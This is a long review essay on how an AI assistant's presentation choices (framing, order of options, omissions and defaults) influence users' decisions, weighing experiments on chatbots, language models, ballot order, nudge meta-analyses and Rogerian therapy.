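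The sentence "girls are as good as boys at maths" treats boys, the group mentioned second, as the standard. Someone who thinks boys are better at maths is more likely to say this than the reverse. Holmes and colleagues also measured how well readers pick up such hints by asking them what a journalist who wrote similar sentences about two invented peoples probably believed. Readers who did well on these questions were more likely to pick the group that the report had used as the standard. Scores on a test of reflective thinking didn't significantly predict this choice. The link with picking up hints held in a second experiment, which included groups with no reputation for maths, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. This suggests that framing effects don't come only from careless reading.

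This supports Sher and McKenzie, with one reservation. Readers can reasonably infer what a writer believes, but adopting that belief is a further step, especially when the two groups did equally well according to the report.

Some framing effects also look like plain mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better in both cases because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. Another 86 people saw the two pairs with the figures already combined, and all of them chose the better one. The original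 wording does not seem to contain any hint that would justify choosing the worse pair.

In one way, the information account is less reassuring for a designer than the first. Careful users might learn to avoid framing effects if these were only mistakes, but a listener who looks for clues in wording will find them in any wording, because the speaker could always have put it differently. Suppose a company makes its assistant choose between "70 survive" and "30 die" by tossing a coin. The choice then reveals nothing about the operation. A patient who reads the answer as he would read a doctor's, where looking for such clues serves him well, will still be misled into feeling more confident after "70 survive" and less confident after "30 die".

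The account also complicates any test of neutral presentation, because two logically equivalent sentences can still differ in content. Whether they do depends partly on how the assistant, or whoever built it, tends to choose between them.

### Experiments on people who talk to chatbots

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether framing alone can sway people in a conversation. In the study, 336 American adults rated, on a scale from 1 to 8, whether the government should cut or raise defence spending. Each person then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and rated the question again. One chatbot argued for less spending and one for more, both by appealing to careful use of public money, while the third stayed neutral. According to the paper, all three gave the same accurate facts.

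On average, ratings rose by 0.18 points after people used the chatbot that favoured more spending. They fell by 0.25 points after the neutral chatbot and by 0.44 after the one that favoured less spending. Only the chatbot that favoured more spending had a statistically significant difference from the neutral one, at 0.43 points. The difference of 0.19 points between the neutral chatbot and the one that favoured less spending was not significant.

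Even that result doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the researchers instructed both framed chatbots to convince the user "persuasively" and the neutral one to avoid persuading anybody. People may have responded to a chatbot that argued a case, whatever values it appealed to. The experiment does show that an accurate chatbot arguing for one side can shift opinions by a modest amount.

Wise and colleagues also report a *backfire effect*, in which people move away from the position a chatbot argues for, but comparison with a neutral chatbot gives little evidence of it. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured less spending, 12 wanted more spending afterwards, as did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot. Of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured more spending, 11% lowered their rating, compared with 13% after the neutral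 chatbot. The researchers report that over half of these liberals resisted, but that figure comes from 32 people whose ratings didn't change. They call the study exploratory and want others to repeat it.

In a better controlled experiment, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, varied a chatbot's style separately from its use of personal facts. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Real market data supported several rankings about equally well. Each investor then talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again. For half of the investors, the chatbot adapted its style to their personality, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts. For a separately chosen half, it tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job,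 income and age. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking: style matched to personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Changed their ranking: arguments tied to personal context | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking: style | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking: context | 0.98 | 1.48 |

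Personal context clearly made a difference, but not on every measure. When people rated how likely they were to invest in each company, context had no detectable effect on how far they moved towards the chatbot's view. The effect of style on changing one's ranking was just significant (p = 0.044) before Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, but not after. More importantly, style didn't move people any closer to the chatbot's ranking. The study was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could easily have missed a small one, so it doesn't show that style is harmless.

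People who received arguments tied to their own lives noticed the connection and said the chatbot had influenced them more. Their ratings of its trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness were not detectably higher. A company that monitored only satisfaction would therefore have missed the change in users' decisions.

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, also found no overall effect of a chatbot's manner on what people decided. Their 360 participants spent three minutes with one of eight chatbots that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then divided a virtual €10 between this charity and one they already preferred. The combination of traits didn't significantly affect the split, but people tended to give more after using a pessimistic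 chatbot, even though they trusted it less. In a separate check, only 59% of people correctly identified whether a chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive, so the result may partly reflect differences too faint for people to notice.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result on wording. The study asked 391 people in Britain about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Half saw each topic as a positive statement, such as one calling shootouts a good way to decide a match, and half saw the opposite statement. Everyone rated their opinion, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. The wording made no significant difference to how far the comments moved people on any topic. On basic income, support fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale under one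 wording and by 0.36 under the other.

But the wording had already affected the first rating. People who saw the positive statement expressed more support for shootouts and for weight-loss drugs before they read anything else. This suggests that the wording of a question may shift people's initial answers without changing how they respond to arguments afterwards. The study varied the wording of a question, and the wording of an assistant's answer might work differently.

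### Experiments on models alone

An assistant can also pass on a framing effect that comes from the user's own wording. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each ending in a request for advice. They varied the chance of a good outcome and stated it either as a gain, such as a 60% chance of success, or as a loss, such as a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven language models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. No users took part, so the experiment measured the models' advice but not what people did with it.

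The change of wording altered the answer in 32.4% of cases. In 98% of these, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Most often a model answered "uncertain" when the wording described the gain and advised against the action when it described the loss. The answer switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of all cases. The rate of changed answers ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL to 63% for the older GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5 at 33%.

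Chance explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up test that used more conversational language, the same model's answers differed 7% of the time when the wording was repeated and 34% of the time when it was changed. A user who worries about the chance of failure may therefore get more discouraging advice than a hopeful user facing the same odds. If so, the assistant would reinforce the framing each user started with.

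Models can change the tone of what they summarise. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the label changed in 21.9% of cases. Most changes were to or from neutral. For example, summaries of favourable reviews often came out neutral. Complete reversals between positive and negative never exceeded about 2% for any model in either direction.

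This figure is weak evidence about today's assistants, because the models were old and mostly small, and some of the changes may be errors by the model that labelled them. Alessa and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that a change of tone affects readers.

Simulated readers may not fill that gap reliably. Pohl and colleagues had six models play each of their human participants. Among the real participants, the wording of the statement on basic income made almost no difference to how far the comments moved them. When Gemini 3 Flash played the same people, their support fell by 0.54 points under one wording and 0.05 under the other. A company that tested its wording on simulated users could find framing effects that real users don't show, and perhaps miss others that they do.

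### Stating both halves

To reduce this effect, the assistant could give both halves of the figure, saying that 70 of 100 patients survive and 30 die. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three of their models with 32 scenarios. When the question stated both probabilities, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, which is about how often the models changed their answers when asked the same question twice. Instructing a model to work out both probabilities and ignore the framing reduced the share only to 22.8%. A developer could therefore make advice more consistent by rewriting users' figures before they reach the model, though Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

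This shows that the remedy works on models, but human readers may respond differently, and the evidence on them is less direct. In the disease problem, the description of the risky programme gives both possible outcomes, while the description of the sure programme gives only half of its result. When psychologists removed the outcome in which nobody is saved, or in which nobody dies, from the risky programme's description, the framing effect could disappear. When they removed the other outcome instead, the effect grew. The amount of detail in an answer clearly matters, but these experiments don't suggest that adding more always reduces framing. Describing every option in the same way may matter just as much.

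The information account gives another reason to expect some benefit from stating both survival and death rates. If an assistant always gives both, users can't infer anything from its choice of which to mention. But if it mentioned deaths only for the more dangerous operations, users could infer the danger from the mention itself.

Even an assistant that always states both halves has other wording to choose:

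| What is still open | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which half comes first | 70 of 100 survive and 30 die | 30 of 100 die and 70 survive |
| Which option is the standard | Clinic A is as safe as clinic B | Clinic B is as safe as clinic A |
| Which way a difference runs | Plan B pays £200 more than plan A | Plan A pays £200 less than plan B |
| How to divide up the cases | The vaccine works in half of cases and fails in the other half | The vaccine always works against one of two equally common strains and never against the other |

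The vaccine example comes from an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman describe. People found a vaccine that cut their risk from 20% to 10% more attractive when it was described as fully protective against one strain than when it was described as effective in half of cases. Those descriptions stated the failures less fully than the table does, and the effect might be smaller with fuller ones. But adding the missing information wouldn't determine which description to use, since both leave something out.

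Giving both the survival and death figures also leaves open how the assistant connects them to the man who asked. The assistant could tell him that 70 of 100 patients survive and 30 die, and then remind him either that he has two young children or that he badly wants to get back to work. Both answers would state the risk in full, but Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that people may choose differently depending on which part of their lives the assistant brings up.

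## How order, omission and defaults change choices

Even if the assistant gives the man full and evenly worded figures for both clinics, it has to name one first. It has probably left out several others, and it may finish by offering to book him in at clinic A. The order, the omissions and the offer can each affect where he goes, without any change to how the two clinics are described.

### The advantage of coming first

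An *order effect* is a change in choice caused by the position of an option or a piece of information. Psychologists call the effect *primacy* when it favors earlier items and *recency* when it favors later ones. Primacy can arise because people often stop at the first option that seems good enough. Recency is probably more likely when people rely on memory, such as when a voice assistant reads out a list and the last option is easiest to remember.

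Some of the clearest evidence of primacy comes from California. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and ballots list the candidates in that order, so who comes first doesn't depend on popularity or merit. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used this lottery to study 29,076 local elections from 1995 to 2021. Coming first raised a white man's chance of winning by just under 2.5 percentage points, and a non-white woman's by almost nine. The differences between groups were widest in races with many candidates and in races held alongside national elections, when voters tend to know less about local candidates.

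Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found that first-listed candidates for California city councils and school boards won four to five percentage points more often than they would have without an order effect. Being listed first can decide a race. The Center for Civic Design (2025) describes a study of New York City elections in which the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winner's margin.

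A lottery set the ballot order, so the order gave these voters no information about the candidates. An assistant's users may assume that it names the best clinic first and treat first place partly as a recommendation, so the effect could be larger than on a ballot. But a patient facing an operation has more reason to read the whole list than a voter choosing a school board.

An experiment with shoppers was less conclusive. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked 30 people to make 50 choices each between two similar products from an online shop. People were 4 points more likely to choose a product if they viewed it first, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the ballot results, because with 1,500 choices the margin of error is at least five points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large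 as the one for non-white women in California. The shoppers could also compare prices and ratings, while many voters in local races have little information except names.

Cherep and colleagues gave the same choices to 17 language models, and some reacted far more strongly than people did. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose a product if it came first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. When the two products had equal ratings, most models favoured the second. These are older models, and newer ones may be steadier. But if an assistant recommends one product from a web page, the order of products on that page can affect a user who never sees it.

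### A summary before or after the reviews

Order also matters for information about a single option. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 American adults four products from Amazon and asked them to imagine buying each one for a friend. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

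The summary moved people's ratings in its own direction by about 0.39 points when they read it after the reviews and about 0.89 points when they read it before. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had the most effect. The researchers estimate that a negative summary shown first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by 0.3. Part of this gap may exist because people already liked the products after reading the sellers' descriptions, which left little room for ratings to rise.

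These people may not have made a mistake. Someone who has just read the reviews has less to learn from a summary of them, so it makes sense to respond to it less. The figures describe the change immediately after people read the summary, and some of it probably didn't last. Reviews that contradicted the other source moved people further than reviews that agreed with it, so a person who kept reading could recover from a misleading summary. The danger is greater for people who stop at the summary, and Amazon puts its summary above the reviews.

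People were also poor at noticing what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the summary changed a person's rating more than the reviews did, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite error occurred in only about 5% of cases. A company that asked its users what had influenced them would therefore tend to underestimate the effect of its summaries.

### What shuffling the order achieves

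A simple remedy is to put the options in a random order for each user. Suppose that 40% of patients would choose clinic A, 35% B and 25% C if order made no difference. Suppose also that being listed first adds 6 points to a clinic's share and takes 3 from each of the others.

| Order | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| A always first | 46% | 32% | 22% |
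| B always first | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| C always first | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Shuffled for each user | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Among 3,000 patients, shuffling puts each of the three clinics first for about 1,000. Each clinic gains 60 patients in the group where it comes first and loses 30 in each of the other two, so it ends up with the share it would have had without an order effect. This is fair to the clinics, but, as with two clinics, each patient still sees one order. In each group, 60 patients choose a clinic because it comes first, which makes 180 in all, the same number as if A had come first for everybody.

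Shuffling gives the right totals only because first place adds the same amount to every clinic's share. In California, first place helped some candidates much more than others. Suppose it adds 9 percentage points for C but only 3 for A or B, again taken equally from the other two. Shuffling then gives C 27% instead of 25%, because all three clinics come first equally often but C gains more each time.

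How often the company shuffles also matters. California draws one alphabet per election, so the candidate at the top keeps that advantage throughout the race. This is fair over many elections, but not within a single one. Rotating the order between groups of voters, as New York City did, shares the advantage among the candidates within a race. An assistant that draws a new order for every conversation likewise shares the advantage among clinics. If the company shuffles its list once and stores the result, one clinic has the advantage until the next shuffle.

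Shuffling can also hide an order effect from a tester. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had language models recommend one of two products, with each product listed first in half of the trials. Their main model, the older GPT-4o, chose the first option 56% of the time, and a small Llama model did so about 97% of the time. As they point out, a model that always picked the first option would choose each product exactly half the time in this test. Anyone who saw only those totals might conclude that the model had no preference and ignored order. A tester needs to compare the results for the two orders.

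A random order also loses the benefit of a helpful one. If the assistant knows which clinic does best with a patient's condition, the patient may want to read about that clinic first. A designer could instead sort the clinics by a rule that users can see, such as highest survival rate for the operation first. The top clinic would still gain from its position, but users would know why it was listed first, and a tester could check whether the assistant had followed the rule.

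### Options the answer never names

Shuffling the list doesn't help a clinic that isn't on it. Suppose the assistant names only A and B, and one in five of the patients who would have chosen C already know about it and still go there. C's share falls from 25% to 5%, a loss of 20 points, compared with 3 points in the earlier example, where another clinic came first. Unless most patients can find C by themselves, leaving it out reduces its share far more than putting it last.

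If B and C are both small local clinics and A is a large hospital in the city, most of the patients C loses may choose B instead. An assistant can therefore favour B simply by not mentioning C. Every sentence in its answer could still be true, as in the prosecutor's choice of tests.

Users may not realise that something is missing. After each product, Wang and colleagues asked people whether they had all the information they needed. People said they did in 89% of responses when the summary and the reviews agreed, compared with 81% when the two conflicted. Yet the people who saw agreement had read only praise or only complaints about products that had received both. This analysis of written comments was exploratory, but it suggests that a one-sided answer can seem more complete than a balanced one. Users may also not look further. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI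 summary in their search results are less likely to click on the links.

An assistant can't avoid omission by naming every option, because a large city may have dozens of clinics and a full list would be of little use to most patients. A company can instead state a rule for inclusion, such as every clinic within 30 miles that performs the operation, and tell the user how many others it left out. The rule isn't neutral, since a 30-mile limit favours some clinics over others. But a tester needs a rule to determine which clinics should be listed, and could then compare the answer with a register of clinics to find any that the assistant wrongly omitted.

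### Why people keep the default

The best-known experiment on defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing, is by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003). According to Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, they asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state and had to accept or change their status as organ donors. 42% became donors when they had to opt in, while 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out. Both groups had the same options, though the decision was imaginary and had no real consequences for them.

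Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping the default usually takes less effort than changing it. People may also assume that whoever set the default thinks it is the right choice for most people. Finally, they may judge gains and losses relative to the default, in which case loss aversion gives them a reason to keep it.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect of a default was about 0.68 standard deviations. If two options are equally attractive, that means roughly 63% of people choose an option when it is the default and 37% choose it when the other one is. Defaults had a larger effect when they conveyed a recommendation or seemed to reflect the status quo. They also had a larger effect in consumer decisions than in environmental ones.

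The effect of defaults varied widely across the studies. Several found no significant effect, and two found that people avoided the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) gives an I² of 98% for the studies, which means that nearly all of the variation in their results comes from something other than chance. A designer therefore can't assume that a particular default will have the average effect.

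In conversation, a default can also be a text that stands unless the user changes it. Three things commonly act as defaults:

| What the assistant does | What happens if the user does nothing | Why the user may leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a plan and says it will go ahead unless told otherwise | It books clinic A | Objecting takes effort, and the plan looks like advice |
| Drafts a letter to the surgeon | The surgeon reads the assistant's wording | Rewriting takes effort, and the draft becomes the starting point for any changes |
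| Calls pension plan A "your current plan" | She stays in plan A | Plan B looks like a departure, with its own gains and losses |

A suggestion becomes a default when the assistant acts on it, or builds the rest of the conversation around it, unless the user objects. If nothing happens when the user ignores it, it is not quite a default. A single draft contains many small defaults. For example, a man who asks for a letter about his operation may correct the date but leave in a sentence that accepts the surgeon's first choice of treatment.

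A default may still influence users after one cause of its influence is removed. If the assistant said it had picked clinic A at random, nobody should take this as advice, but users would still have to reply to book another clinic. If both clinics were equally easy to book, users might still choose the one the assistant had suggested. Telling users about a default may not be enough either. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, disclosing a nudge does not change how susceptible people are to it, but whether they already wanted the option does. This need not conflict with the 78% reduction in a harmful model's influence, because the interface that achieved it did more than disclose a nudge.

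An assistant comes closest to avoiding a default by waiting for the user to choose before it acts. Doing nothing is still a default, though, because a user who asks for an appointment and never replies to the assistant's questions won't get one. Users who ask an assistant to arrange something may also not want to decide every detail.

### Calling an option "current" in a chat

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports a test of one of these defaults in conversations with 1,100 people. After small talk about a topic such as music, a scripted chatbot gave each person one of three decisions adapted from earlier research. Each decision had two options, and the chatbot either described one as the existing arrangement or presented both as new.

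One decision was about how to divide a safety budget between cars and roads, and another was a choice between jobs at two colleges. These are the results after a simple conversation:

| Option | Chosen when the other option was current | Chosen when neither was current | Chosen when it was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 60% on cars and 40% on roads | 14% | 23% | 51% |
| Work at college A | 53% | 55% | 70% |

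Compared with the baseline in the middle column, describing the 60/40 budget as the current one raised the share of people choosing it by 28 points. Describing the other budget as current lowered the 60/40 budget's share by 9 points. For college A, almost all of the effect came from describing the person as already working there.

Pilli and Nallur report no significant effect in the third decision, a choice between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment. But their printed counts seem to show the largest effect in the study, with 74% choosing the moderate-risk investment when it was the current one and 22% when the high-risk investment was. The most likely explanation is an error in the table. If the two labels were swapped in one condition, the shares choosing the moderate-risk investment would be 74% when it was current, 73% when neither was, and 78% when the high-risk one was, which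 fits both the text and the tiny effect size reported. The null result should be checked against the published data before anyone relies on it.

Some people first had a harder conversation, in which they had to compare several artists' fees and remember the details. They found it much more demanding, but Pilli and Nallur saw no evidence that it made them more likely to choose the current option. This is weak evidence against the idea that people stick with what they have mainly because they are too tired to think.

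People can have good reasons to prefer the current option, so not all of the effect is bias. Moving from one coast to the other for a new job is expensive and disruptive, and someone who already works at college A can avoid that by staying. An existing budget may also reflect what experts decided last year. The word "current" therefore gives relevant information in these scenarios, as "recommended" can in a list of clinics. If the pension customer is in plan A, the assistant should likewise tell her so, because leaving may mean paying fees or losing a guarantee. But it can avoid calling a plan "current" when she has only discussed it.

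### How large the effects are

Results such as 42% against 82% are famous partly because they are striking. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated how strong such effects are in general by combining 447 results from 212 publications on choice architecture of all kinds. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 41% to about 59%.

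Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that publication bias could account for most of this effect. Suppose researchers run 100 small studies of a nudge that does nothing. By luck, two or three will find a significant effect in the expected direction. If journals publish only those, the published average will be well above zero. Chance results must be larger to reach significance in small studies than in large ones, so bigger reported effects in small studies are one sign of this bias. Mertens and colleagues had noticed this pattern but considered the bias moderate. Maier and colleagues called it severe and combined several statistical models to correct for it.

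| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as simpler wording | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (range 0.00 to 0.43) |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (range 0.00 to 0.14) |

The title of their paper is easy to misread as evidence that nudges have no effect. For information and assistance, the data did favour an average effect of zero. For all nudges together, and for the group that includes defaults, an average of zero fitted the data about as well as an average above it, so the analysis neither established an effect nor ruled one out. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later and larger synthesis with a similar result. It covered 14 meta-analyses and about 30 million participants, and its small average effect became indistinguishable from zero after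 correction.

Other critics argue that any single average is nearly meaningless. The research blog Data Colada objected that Mertens and colleagues had pooled studies with too little in common. One of the pooled studies found that cafeteria customers ate more when staff served larger portions, with an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that this number is so high mainly because many customers finished their plates and so got identical scores. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations.

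Replication Index also points out that real effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. The models used to correct for bias assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. When the centre of the curve is close to zero, this implies that many nudges backfired and that nobody published the results. That may be true, but the published results would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones.

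Either way, the corrected average shows whether nudges usually push people in the intended direction, which is what a government that wants more people to save needs to know. A company's claim that its presentation is neutral is false if the presentation pushes people in either direction, so testing that claim requires the size of the effects regardless of direction. According to Replication Index's reanalysis, the model that gives an average of 0.04 also implies that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Taken at face value, this makes their typical size, ignoring direction, about 0.24, or 55% of people choosing an option instead of 45%. The figure is rough because it assumes the disputed bell curve and because researchers choose nudges that they expect to work. Most differences between two ordinary answers are probably smaller.

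Government trials give a better idea of what to expect from modest changes. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of selective publication by obtaining the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for public bodies. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the government trials. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

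The 1.4-point figure is for government nudges that were mostly changes to letters and emails, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default. The figure is therefore consistent with the much larger effects found for defaults. A letter is also very different from a conversation, in which the assistant can answer objections and return to a point.

The claim that "no presentation is neutral" concerns both whether presentation affects decisions and how much. On whether it does, the claim is partly right. California's lottery alone proves that order can change decisions even when it carries no information, so fair content doesn't guarantee a neutral presentation. But the evidence doesn't establish that *every* change of presentation affects every decision, and some experiments found no detectable effect.

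Order, defaults and omission differ in how much they change choices. Order and small changes to a letter often seem to shift choices by a few percentage points. Defaults can shift them by tens of points, though they don't always. When an option is omitted, almost no one who hadn't already heard of it may choose it. A designer with limited time should therefore consider what the assistant leaves out and what its defaults are before considering the order of options.

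Even so, a shift of a few percentage points can matter a great deal when a company has many users. If ten million people ask an assistant about their pensions, a shift of 1.4 points changes 140,000 decisions. A small test would probably miss it. The typical nudge in the academic trials was given to a group of 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. A company could test two ways of presenting the plans on groups that size, find no significant difference, and still be moving tens of thousands of people from one plan to the other.

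## Systems that only ask questions, reflect or decline to answer

A company could try to avoid all these effects by building an assistant that only asks users about their situation, reflects back what they said or declines to answer. It would recommend nothing, state no facts and name no options. If even this assistant influences people, an ordinary one can hardly avoid doing so. Psychologists were debating a human version of it long before chatbots were widely known.

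### Rogers and ELIZA

In the 1940s the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed *non-directive therapy*, in which the client decides what to talk about and the therapist tries to understand and accept it. Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, told therapists to avoid advice, persuasion, interpretation and even questions. Instead, the therapist mostly restates the client's feelings, which is called reflection.

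A psychology textbook from Macmillan reprints part of a session that shows how much choice reflection leaves the therapist. Someone had told the client that he was no good. The client wept, stayed silent for 20 seconds and then said that he didn't care. Carl Rogers replied that some part of him seemed to care, because some part of him was weeping. Rogers could have reflected the words instead of the tears, and the conversation would probably have gone differently. Rogers conceded that nobody can be totally non-directive.

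In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated this kind of therapist. It looked for a keyword in what the user typed and used a fixed rule to turn the sentence into a reply. Prospect's *Your chatbot doesn't love you* (2025) quotes one rule, which replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and kept the words that followed. If the man who needs an operation typed "I am afraid of surgery", the reply would be "How long have you been afraid of surgery". He would then be talking about the history of his fear rather than whether the operation is dangerous.

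When a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA responded to the one with the highest priority. In Weizenbaum's script, "computer" ranked above "mother", so a user who typed that her mother had bought a computer would get a question about computers. This ranking steered the conversation even though nothing rewarded the program for it and no advertiser had paid for it. It is unknown whether it also changed what anyone did afterwards, as Prospect mentions only that users felt heard and understood.

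### Truax's analysis of Rogers's sessions

In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), the psychologist Charles Truax tested whether Rogers's choices followed a pattern. He took excerpts from recordings of one long, successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. Raters scored the client's statements on nine qualities, including insight, anxiety and similarity to Rogers's way of speaking, and scored Rogers's replies for empathy, warmth and directiveness.

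For five of the nine qualities, the scores for Rogers's replies depended on what the client had just said, so he was not accepting everything equally. For example, he responded differently to statements that showed more insight. Most of these five qualities changed over the course of the therapy in the direction his responses favoured, while most of the other four did not.

Truax concluded that Rogers had been *reinforcing* certain kinds of statements, meaning that his responses made them more frequent. But Truax studied only one client and had no comparison group. A client who is getting better will probably show more insight whatever the therapist does, so Rogers may just have been responding to the client's progress. The study is good evidence that Rogers responded selectively, but much weaker evidence that this changed the client.

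### What a murmur can do

An experiment can separate these two possibilities, because the experimenter decides what to reinforce. EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning* describes one from the 1950s, in which the psychologist Joel Greenspoon asked people to say all the words they could think of for 50 minutes. After every plural noun, he murmured "mmm-hmm" to some people and "huh-uh" to others. With the rest, he made neither sound. The "mmm-hmm" more than doubled the number of plural nouns, and the "huh-uh" reduced it.

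Greenspoon interviewed the participants afterwards and excluded those who had noticed the link between the murmur and plural nouns. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* reports that the others could not say what had reinforced them or how their speech had changed. If so, he had influenced them without their knowing.

Critics doubted that such short interviews could show this. In the early 1960s Charles Spielberger and others questioned participants at greater length and found that more of them had noticed the pattern, and that those who had noticed accounted for most of the effect. Verplanck (1962), in *Unaware of where's awareness*, disagreed with the critics and argued that researchers should judge by what people do, not by what they say about it. The dispute affects whether the influence counts as hidden, and so whether some philosophers would call it manipulation.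 There was influence either way, since even people who notice the murmur and try to please the experimenter have changed what they say.

*The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (Verplanck, 1955) studied people having ordinary conversations rather than listing words. Experimenters responded to every opinion a person stated by agreeing with it or paraphrasing it. People began to state opinions more often, and most stated fewer once the experimenters stopped responding. This seems especially relevant to a reflective chatbot, which routinely paraphrases its users.

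However, the result may not be reliable. Nathan Azrin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1961 with students as experimenters and at first got similar results. They then found that many of the students had not followed the procedure or had made up data, and that the results tended to match whatever theory the students had heard beforehand.

*The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* (Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh, 2018, translated from a 1989 chapter) describes how psychologists used the murmur experiments to argue that Rogers's therapy was directive. Eelen and colleagues find the experiments somewhat naive in hindsight, because researchers decided in advance what would count as a reward, regardless of who gave it and to whom. A murmur from a trusted therapist may have more or less effect than one from a stranger. They still think that every therapist steers, and that anyone who justifies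 a technique by saying "I'm doing this to…" is already a manipulator. Their claim about manipulation is too broad if manipulation has to be objectionable, but it is reasonable as a claim about influence.

Greenspoon could encourage plural nouns by murmuring only because he stayed silent after other words. If a chatbot replies "tell me more" when a user mentions her childhood but not when she mentions her job, it may likewise teach her to talk about her childhood. If it gave the same reply to everything, it couldn't favour one topic over another.

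### Being asked about an intention

Questions might also influence people even if nothing responds to their answers. Asking people about a behaviour can change what they do, which is called the *question-behaviour effect*. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which students who were asked whether they intended to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. One explanation is that a question draws attention to the behaviour or its consequences.

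Estimates of the effect have shrunk as the studies have improved:

| Analysis | Studies included | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 2015 | 116 tests, any behaviour | 0.24 |
| Miles and colleagues, 2020 | 43 randomised trials, health behaviour | 0.06 |
| The same, preregistered trials only | 6 | −0.02 (range −0.07 to 0.04) |

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, found that asking people whether they intend or expect to do something has an average effect equivalent to raising the share who do it from 45% to 55%. In a commentary with the same main title, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) objected that the 2015 analysis included studies without random assignment. They also warned of publication bias, because researchers often test the effect only as a secondary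 part of a larger study.

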